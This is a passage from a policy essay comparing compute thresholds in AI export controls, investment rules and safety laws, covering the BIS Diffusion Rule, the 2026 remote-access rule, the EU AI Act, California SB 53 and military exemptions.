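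In their account, AI research leads to that point. Once a model can do the work of a leading AI researcher, its developer can run thousands of copies at many times human speed. Those copies build a better model, which does the research even faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a developer might make a decade of progress in a year. If so, an initial lead of a few months could become very large.

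They also think the same route could lead to catastrophe. A developer racing through those steps might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control, in which case it could dominate its rivals. Either prospect would give rival governments reason to stop the project, and the three expect them to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This is the best argument available for a single threshold because it identifies one ability, automated AI research, that is worth catching early for both aims and will most likely appear first in models with very large training runs.

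The first difficulty is that a lead in AI matters in war only if it lasts long enough to turn into military power, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. Ships and missiles take years to build, even if an AI designs them quickly. Cyber weapons are an exception, because a state can use them as soon as it has them. The argument is therefore much more convincing if the research loop speeds up as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, which is the claim their critics are least willing to accept.

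The critics have some historical support. Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), finds that countries gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first. On his account, the United States pulled ahead in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained so many ordinary engineers. If the same holds for AI, how many people have access to a good model, and therefore inference compute, matters more than who completes the biggest training run. Superintelligence might be an exception, because it could do the engineers' work itself.

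A lead in AI is also not yet decisive against another nuclear power, because a state with missiles hidden in submarines can still destroy an attacker that has better AI. Advanced AI might eventually change this by finding the submarines or stopping the missiles.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend different tools for different threats. They want deterrence to restrain the great powers. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, they recommend tracking chips and protecting model weights.

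### How far the overlap goes

In the earlier two-curve model, overlap between military value and catastrophic danger brings the two best thresholds close together. For an ability such as breaking into hardened networks, M(x) and C(x) are nearly the same curve, because one skill makes a model both useful and dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shared curve has a slope of 2, that denial should begin at a probability of one in five, and that risk reduction should begin at one in ten because a missed catastrophe is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then 0.69 powers of ten below the centre of the curve for denial and 1.10 below it for risk reduction. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 2.5, compared with nearly 50,000 in the earlier example, so using a single threshold between them would do little harm.

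If a missed catastrophe were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor would rise to about 40. That is still modest, so a shared upper threshold for general-purpose models is reasonable. It would most naturally require testing before release and strong protection for the weights, since theft would defeat both the military and safety aims.

Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet OpenAI almost certainly trained it with more than 10^25 operations and probably with more than 10^26. A threshold at either number would have covered Sol as well as the two models that succeeded. Tests could then have told them apart, but a rule that refused exports based on compute alone would have treated all three alike.

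A shared upper threshold would also leave the small military systems uncovered, from drone guidance to face recognition.

A compute threshold also doesn't determine whose models to restrict. The models that solved Zero Energy are American, and the US government is one of OpenAI's customers. A policy of denial would keep such models from China but let OpenAI build them. A policy of risk reduction would limit OpenAI too. In 2026 American officials did some of both. They asked American companies to pause the cryptography work, partly for fear of China, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Martin reports that China's top intelligence official has also warned about frontier AI. If Beijing adopted the same threshold, it would presumably apply it to American models first.

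## What happened when one US rule used a single threshold for both aims?

The United States has tried one regime for both aims. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered both the chips needed to train the most capable models and the weights of finished models, for buyers in every country. BIS set the threshold for weights at 10^26 training operations. No company ever had to comply, because the Trump administration announced, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026.

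### Two aims in one preamble

BIS listed four dangers together, citing the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and help governments abuse human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Military uses and surveillance had been the reasons for the 2022 chip controls. The worry about non-experts came from the same thinking as Executive Order 14110, and cyberattacks matter for both aims.

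The argument for treating all four together was that they depend on the same things. Anyone who wants a frontier model must either train it on thousands of advanced chips or obtain weights that someone else has trained, so controls on chips and weights should hinder a foreign army and a terrorist group alike. The argument is stronger for weights than for chips, because a terrorist group might steal a model but is very unlikely to build a data centre and train one. The chip controls therefore mainly served denial.

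### The threshold for model weights

BIS added a new classification number, ECCN 4E091, to the US export-control list for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Operations used for fine-tuning counted towards the total, but those used to collect and prepare data did not.

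BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10^26. First, weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. The first reason resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues set for supercomputers. BIS also wrote that models below the threshold had already shown worrying capabilities, so 10^26 marked where control became feasible more than where danger began. The second reason was a forecast, and the rule included no test of whether it came true.

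BIS would presume denial of licences to export these weights to most countries. To justify this, it gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights. The organisation might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and copies could then spread anywhere. Refusing exports is the usual tool of strategic denial, but here it was also meant to prevent a catastrophe.

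The threshold could also rise as open-weight models improved, because BIS exempted any closed-weight model less capable than the best open-weight one, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Thieves would have little reason to steal such a model when a better one was free to download. BIS expressed this limit in the regulation as the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. That number depends on whose training methods one assumes, and BIS thought closed-weight developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute.

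If the rule had survived, it would probably have controlled each closed-weight model only briefly, because the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier by Raschka's figures from December 2026. Lifting the control on older models makes sense for strategic denial, since a rival can already download something as good, but it is much harder to justify for risk reduction. Once anyone can download a model that helps people make weapons, the public is in more danger, yet the rule would have responded only by lifting the control on equivalent closed-weight models.

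Open-weight models were exempt, however much compute their developers had used. BIS knew of none above 10^26 operations and thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. It judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks, partly because independent researchers could use them to study safety and build defences. People could also fine-tune an open model without bringing it under the control, as long as they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

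Under the exemption, an American company could have published a model trained with 10^27 operations for anyone in China to download, while BIS would by default have denied the company's request to send a private copy to a Polish bank.

### Country tiers and chip allowances

BIS sorted countries into three groups, much as its predecessor agency had done for supercomputers in 1996. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls these groups tiers. The limits below are in TPP, and an Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

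| Group | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certified that they would follow certain terms | No licence for companies based there, if they stored the weights securely |
| Tier 2: most other countries | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer with notice only; beyond that, licences up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | Denial presumed for local companies, but Tier 1 companies could store weights there securely |
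| Tier 3: Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Denial presumed | Denial presumed |

A partner needed measures against the diversion of technology and an industry likely to use AI for the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Neither condition concerned how carefully a country's developers tested their models. A reckless company in France could have bought as many chips as it could afford, while a careful one in Switzerland would have shared a national allowance. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. Poland was in the middle tier, as it had been for supercomputers.

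The smallest allowance, 26.9 million TPP, equals about 1,700 H200s. At their theoretical speed, using 16-bit numbers, those chips would need nearly two years to do 10^26 operations, the threshold for weights. The national allowance of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H200s, which could do it in a little over three weeks. A Tier 2 country that put all its chips in one data centre could have trained a model above the threshold. BIS would double the allowance for a government that gave suitable security assurances.

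BIS accepted this because it had based the larger allowances on where it expected the frontier to be. It said Tier 2 buyers would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". Data-centre operators that passed a security review could have up to 633 million TPP in each country at the start of 2025, rising to about 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about twelve months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. The rule thus had one threshold for weights but based its chip limits on a separate forecast.

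The year's lead mainly served denial and a third aim, American leadership in AI, which the 2018 export-control law treats as part of national security. To protect that leadership, BIS also limited where some of the largest companies could build. An American company with a worldwide authorisation could put no more than half its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than a quarter outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1.

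BIS also made a safety argument for the delay: staged access would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread. This is reasonable, but the delay helps only if someone uses the time, and the rule did not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Cloud companies and models trained at home

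A company can also train a model on rented computers, so BIS added a warning for cloud providers. If a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside Tier 1, even through an American subsidiary, it was supposed to treat this as a red flag and ask whether the customer planned to export the model. The customer might send the weights to its parent company without a licence, and the provider might be liable for aiding the violation. Similarly, buyers of chips in allied Tier 1 countries had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside Tier 1 for training such models, according to the regulatory text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

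Both provisions depended on where the customer was based, so they would have covered a careful Indian company but not an American customer with poor security or reckless plans.

The rule required almost nothing of an American company that trained a dangerous model at home. BIS's legal power covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods and technology abroad, so the rule did not restrict training in the United States. It also placed no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet, to customers in any country. The security conditions for model weights applied to copies stored abroad, and developers did not have to report their training runs. In the preamble, BIS quoted President Biden's warning that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent", but the rule did not provide a way to prevent an accident in an American laboratory.

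Executive Order 14110 covered part of this gap by requiring American developers to report on models above the same threshold. But the order and the Diffusion Rule were in force together for only a week before President Trump revoked the order.

### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that the department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of AI innovation and "maintain global AI dominance". According to Gupta and Reddie, the department also objected to the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. The reasons GAO quotes do not address whether stolen weights could help terrorists.

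The department issued new guidance around the same time. According to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, under the guidance an exporter might need a licence to supply chips or cloud services for training a Chinese company's model if the exporter knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This end-use control depended on the purpose of the work rather than the size of the training run.

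The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that it did, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it. BIS meanwhile sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

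In December 2025 the administration also decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China and to take a share of the revenue. The H200 scores more than three times BIS's 4,800 TPP threshold. In January 2026 BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision kept the 4,800 threshold, but BIS would now consider sales to China case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 TPP and had less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

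Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity needed for them, and China can receive at most half as many chips of a given type as American customers do. For security, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen its remote users, and the bans on military uses still apply.

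BIS did not estimate what a military could do with chips at this speed, although GAO had criticised the same omission for supercomputers in the 1990s. BIS evidently chose the numbers to fit particular chips, since it describes the rule as covering the H200 "and its equivalents". The exception applies only to chips sent to China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. This difference is hard to explain as strategic denial, because American officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

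BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also created the new control on data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also removed ECCN 4E091, the category for model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturers and still applies its controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

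### Did commercial interests move the threshold?

Gupta and Reddie use these events to argue that compute thresholds drift. In their account, the government never gave a testable definition of the harm it wanted to prevent, so the compute figure became the objective. When companies complained, officials could change the rules without showing that any threat had shrunk. The debate turned into a negotiation over industrial advantage, they write, and security became "a label attached to whatever threshold was convenient".

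Gupta and Reddie overstate how vague the aims were. BIS named specific dangers, including the troubleshooting advice that a model might give someone trying to make a chemical weapon. But it did not show how much more likely those dangers became at 10^26 operations, or say what evidence would justify a change. Gupta and Reddie are right that these gaps made the rule easy to abandon, because the new administration did not have to rebut any finding about terrorists or the Chinese military.

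A better definition might not have saved the rule. Executive Order 14110 defined dangerous models by what they could do, and its reporting requirements cost companies far less than losing sales, yet it lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on his first day in office along with many of Biden's other orders, so the change of administration explains that reversal better than commercial pressure does.

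Morrison Foerster writes that US partners and allies protested against the Diffusion Rule, as did companies. The country tiers gave them good reason. Seventeen members of the European Union faced limits on chip imports that their neighbours did not, and American cloud companies faced caps on where they could build as well as the loss of some sales. Both the allies and the companies would probably have objected just as strongly if BIS had defined the dangers precisely, because they objected to the restrictions on countries that were not rivals.

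The H200 decision fits Gupta and Reddie's account better. The same administration was in office before and after it, allies had not been asking for Chinese companies to get better chips, and the government stood to receive part of the revenue. BIS gave a security reason, that the sales would support American leadership in AI, but that aim is broad enough to justify either selling chips or refusing to sell them.

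Commercial interests do not always win, however. Besides the data-centre control, the November 2026 rule requires new licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, a requirement chip makers had good reason to dislike. Morrison Foerster describes global concern about smuggling to China and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress, so political pressure to deny access to chips can also change where the controls are set.

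Controls on stolen or misused weights had no comparable support. Industry and allies had objected most to the limits on chips, but BIS had put both controls in one rule, so the first American export control on model weights ended along with the chip allowances.

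## How far apart are today's thresholds on a common scale?

Now that BIS has deleted the control on model weights, US export rules are based on the speed of chips and data centres. Safety laws in Europe, some American states and South Korea use the total number of operations that went into training a model. Converting speed into total operations depends on how long a customer runs the machines and how efficiently.

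### The remote-access rule of November 2026

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in January 2009 that American export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import restricted chips could therefore rent the same chips in Malaysia. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to stop this kind of circumvention through data centres in third countries. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

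Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required suppliers to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in the embargo group in January 2025, among them China, Russia and Iran but also Haiti and Zimbabwe.

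BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them. The control applies even if an operator starts serving Chinese customers long after buying the chips, and it covers foreign-made servers containing American chips, however small the chips' share of the value. It is less clear whose use counts. Wiley describes the limit as computing power for one company, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. Under the plural reading, several small Chinese tenants could exceed it together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting to be major subjects of the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

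Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The one important exemption is for access that customers use exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, and operators must report such access. To use the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is computing, which a simple limit on speed was supposed to make unnecessary.

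A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, describe quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover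 chips that stay in the United States.

### From chip speed to training compute

Dividing TPP by the length of the numbers gives the speed. At 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, the same as an H200, so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they reach 40% of their theoretical speed, a run of 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, gives:

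7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit, 16-bit numbers | Time at the limit, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10^24 | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The assumed 40% is, if anything, slightly high. Meta reported that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which works out to about 35% of the chips' theoretical 16-bit speed. On 760 H100s, the same run would have taken more than four and a half years. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours for V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That is about five months on 760 chips, so a Chinese company could still train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size without exceeding the limit.

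A FLOP total counts every operation as one regardless of bit length, while TPP gives longer operations more weight. A developer training in 8 bits can do up to twice as many operations as in 16 bits under the same TPP limit, and the 8-bit column shows this best case. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8 bits but still averaged only about a third of the chips' 16-bit speed.

Utilisation changes the result by a similar amount. A 90-day run gives about 1.2 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and 16 bits, and about 7 × 10^24 at 60% and 8 bits, both below 10^25.

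Using several providers could make much more difference. A company that rented the full 12 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators would reach 10^25 operations in 39 days and 10^26 in about 13 months, at 16 bits and 40%. Training a single model this way would be difficult because the sites would have to exchange updates constantly, and BIS might then treat them as linked. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* discusses the same technical problem for Europe, noting that distributed training adds no chips but affects whether those at separate sites can work as one resource large enough for frontier training. A company could avoid the problem by giving each provider a separate job, such as generating synthetic data at one and running experiments at another. There is plenty of capacity to divide, since Europe alone had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, more than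 160 times the limit.

The limit also doesn't restrict how long a customer can train, and a customer who starts from someone else's open-weight model skips most of the work. Ninety days at the limit provides about three-quarters of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3, all of which could go into reinforcement learning on an existing model. The rule also doesn't distinguish training from use. If one of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's test network took 1.5 × 10^20 operations, as guessed earlier, 760 H100s could in principle run about 170 such attacks a day.

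BIS's stated purpose for the rule, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) A limit of 12 million TPP is strict for that purpose. The Diffusion Rule had allowed most buyers 26.9 million TPP a year with little paperwork, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice on that allowance, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The new limit is less than half as high, and it is fixed, whereas a buyer's stock of chips could have grown each year under the Diffusion Rule.

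Smuggled chips probably matter more. Nanos and colleagues estimate from trade statistics and their own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. About 760 H100s need one megawatt, including cooling and supporting equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Their firm sells data on the chip supply chain, and mismatched trade figures are weak evidence about any single shipment. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the smuggled chips would be more than 100 times the rental limit for one data centre.

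### The outbound investment rule

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. It is the clearest American example of a rule that combines compute thresholds with end-use controls.

The Treasury bars Americans from investing in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. If the model took more than 10^23 operations but falls below those levels, they may invest but must notify the Treasury. In its 2024 proposal, the Treasury asked for comments on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as possible levels for the ban, and it chose 10^25.

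The rule also bans investment on the basis of purpose, regardless of compute, if a company develops a system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends such a use. The rule's examples include target identification, combat logistics and weapons design. Investment requires notification if the system is merely designed so that a military could use it, or if it is intended for hacking tests or controlling robots. The ban would therefore cover a company that built a ship detector like Zhousidun's for the Chinese navy, although the training run would be far below the lowest compute threshold. The weakness of this test is that investors have to find out what the company intends, and a company that wants American money has an incentive to describe its detector as a tool for harbour management.

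In December 2025, Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extended the restrictions from China to several other countries, including Russia and Iran, and added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the covered technologies. The 2024 thresholds apply until the Treasury replaces them with new regulations, which are due by March 2027.

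### The safety thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties such as documentation.

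California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, uses the same figure in its implementing decree, but a model must meet other conditions too. All these laws also limit their coverage by the developer's size, the place of sale or other tests.

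| Rule | What it measures | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic denial** | | | |
| US chip controls | One chip | 4,800 TPP or more | Licence for China; denial presumed from 21,000 TPP |
| US remote-access rule | Computing power a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries | More than 12 million TPP | Licence for the chips |
| US outbound investment rule | Model developed by a Chinese company | More than 10^25 FLOP (10^24 for biological data), or military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use at any compute | American investment banned |
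| US outbound investment rule | The same | More than 10^23 FLOP | Investor notifies the Treasury |
| **Risk reduction** | | | |
| EU AI Act | Model on the EU market | More than 10^25 FLOP | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | Model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
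| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Model | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus other conditions | Risk assessment and mitigation, results sent to the government |

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 a draft federal bill revived the argument about where to set a safety threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the bill on X in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and said that Anthropic had written it. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected it to eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

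A training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. Only the very largest models had passed that level in 2023. If the compute for leading models has grown fourfold a year since then, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest training runs of late 2026 are more than a hundred times bigger than those of 2023. Any fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies as chips get cheaper.

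Sacks's warning about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to believe, because most start-ups adapt an existing large model or pay for access to one and never train their own from scratch. The warning would be much more serious if a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model had to add the original developer's compute to its own, so the bill's counting rule matters at least as much as its threshold.

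Algorithmic progress also weakens Sacks's case for raising the threshold if the law is meant to prevent misuse. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 performs about as well as one that would have needed 2.5 × 10^26 in early 2023. He has the better case if the law is meant to prevent loss of control, because the threshold can then rise with the frontier.

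The US outbound investment rule already applies the same figure to China. It bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that trains a model above 10^25 operations, on the grounds that this is too dangerous, and Sacks's side has kept the rule. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but then 10^25 marks the rival's progress rather than danger to the public.

### How large the gap is, and why

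Ninety days of computing at the remote-access limit gives about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about one forty-third of the 10^26 that California, New York and South Korea use. A full year gives 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. The investment ban also applies at 10^25, and the lower thresholds for investors' notices and for general-purpose models in Europe are both 10^23.

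Biden's revoked executive order set the reporting threshold for American clusters at 10^20 operations per second, about 130 times the speed that a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence for its chips. This comparison needs no assumption about time or utilisation, because both figures are speeds.

These gaps are small compared with the gap between the thresholds and the compute that some military systems need. A ship detector takes nearly two billion times less compute than the 10^26 threshold. If officials had set the denial thresholds where military usefulness begins, those thresholds would be far below any now in force. Officials instead based them on large general-purpose models, as the safety laws do, and left narrow military systems to end-use controls. The thresholds are fairly close because both kinds of rule track the same models.

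Part of the remaining gap comes from where the controls apply. A government that restricts chips has to act before a model exists and can't check the result, so it needs to set its threshold some margin below the compute used to train the models it wants to prevent. A safety regulator doesn't need that margin because it can count the operations in an actual training run.

The rest of the difference probably comes from who is harmed by mistakes. By the logic of the two-curve model, light duties should start at low compute and harsh ones at high compute. The outbound rule follows this pattern, with notification from 10^23 and a ban from 10^25. The order is reversed between the safety and military rules, since California requires published safety information only from 10^26, while BIS requires a licence for a data centre that would need a decade to reach that level. This could be because American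 officials think missing a militarily useful model is much worse than missing a dangerous one, but it could also be because they care less about false alarms that fall on Chinese companies. An American start-up can complain to Congress about a needless safety report, while a Chinese start-up refused a licence for a harmless model has no such influence, though the American company that loses the sale does.

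## Who should a threshold cover, and who is exempt?

Even if both aims called for the same threshold, it would cover different developers under each. Suppose four developers trained models above 10^26 operations in the same month: a company in Shanghai, one in Paris, one in San Francisco and a US Defense Department laboratory. A supporter of strategic denial would try to stop the Shanghai company, ask the French and American companies to guard their weights, and help the military laboratory, because the policy is meant to keep American forces ahead. A supporter of risk reduction would want rules for all four, because a model that escapes its developer's control does as much damage whoever built it.

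The US outbound investment rule restricts investment in AI for military use at any level of compute, while the EU's AI Act exempts such AI from its requirements. For example, a Chinese firm that builds a ship detector for its navy loses its American investors, but a German firm that builds one for the German navy has no duties under the AI Act.

### What the safety laws leave out

The AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries. It ends when the purpose changes, so a surveillance system built for an army falls under the act if a police force starts using it for ordinary law enforcement.

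The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers finished AI systems, but the 10^25 threshold applies to the general-purpose models inside them. A company that sells a model to both the public and a defence ministry must still test the model and report serious incidents, even though whatever the ministry builds with it is exempt. A model trained solely for a ministry would probably fall outside the act altogether, because its developer never puts it on the market and the act leaves national security to the member states.

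South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but some of its provisions have some of the same effect. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. American states also can't directly regulate federal agencies. A company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish safety information when the Pentagon is a customer, but it need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the model. New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definitions closely, so its reach is probably similar.

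Revenue tests create another gap. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. These tests spare start-ups, but revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training before it sold anything. A government laboratory sells nothing, so a revenue test would exempt it even if the law never mentioned defence.

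### Should the state be exempt?

The simplest argument for exemption is secrecy. If an intelligence agency published test results for a hacking model, rivals would learn which of their defences still worked. But the agency could test the model and keep the results secret, so this doesn't justify skipping the tests. SB 53 already lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security.

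Military needs are a better argument for an exemption. A civilian regulator might stop the release of a model because it can break into hardened networks, but a military cyber unit wants that ability, so a standard written for public products would make no sense there. A long review could also get people killed in a war. These are good reasons not to limit what a military model can do, but poor reasons to drop rules on theft and containment, since an army has at least as much to lose as a company if its hacking model is stolen or escapes.

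Governments also reply that they oversee military AI separately. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, left military and intelligence uses to a national security memorandum, which he signed in October 2024. The accompanying rules barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. Directives like this don't cover much of what analysts do with a general-purpose model, such as ranking targets, and the executive can rewrite them without Congress. Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes a June 2026 bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would put some limits into law. It covers lethal strikes and AI surveillance systems as well as autonomous weapons.

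How much an exemption matters depends on how dangerous the exempt models are compared with the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government projects are 5% of the models above a threshold. If each is as likely as a commercial model to cause a catastrophe, exempting them leaves 5% of the risk outside the rules. If each is five times as likely, perhaps because its users switch off the safeguards and connect it to weapons, the share is

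(5 × 5) / (95 + 5 × 5) ≈ 21%

If each is half as likely, because vetted staff run it on isolated networks, the share is under 3%. Nobody outside government has the information to tell which case is closer to the truth, which is an argument for giving an independent inspector access.

The American nuclear weapons programme offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not the Energy Department's weapons plants. After serious contamination at sites such as Hanford in Washington State, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board's staff have security clearances and inspect secret sites. It can't order a plant to close, but the Energy Secretary has to accept or reject its recommendations in public. A similar board for military AI could check containment and security without releasing test results or deciding which weapons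 to build. Secrecy therefore does not seem to rule out independent oversight, although a board that can only recommend is a fairly weak check.

### An export control on an American company

In June 2026 the US government used a tool of strategic denial on an American company, and Americans lost access to two of its models along with everyone else. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide.

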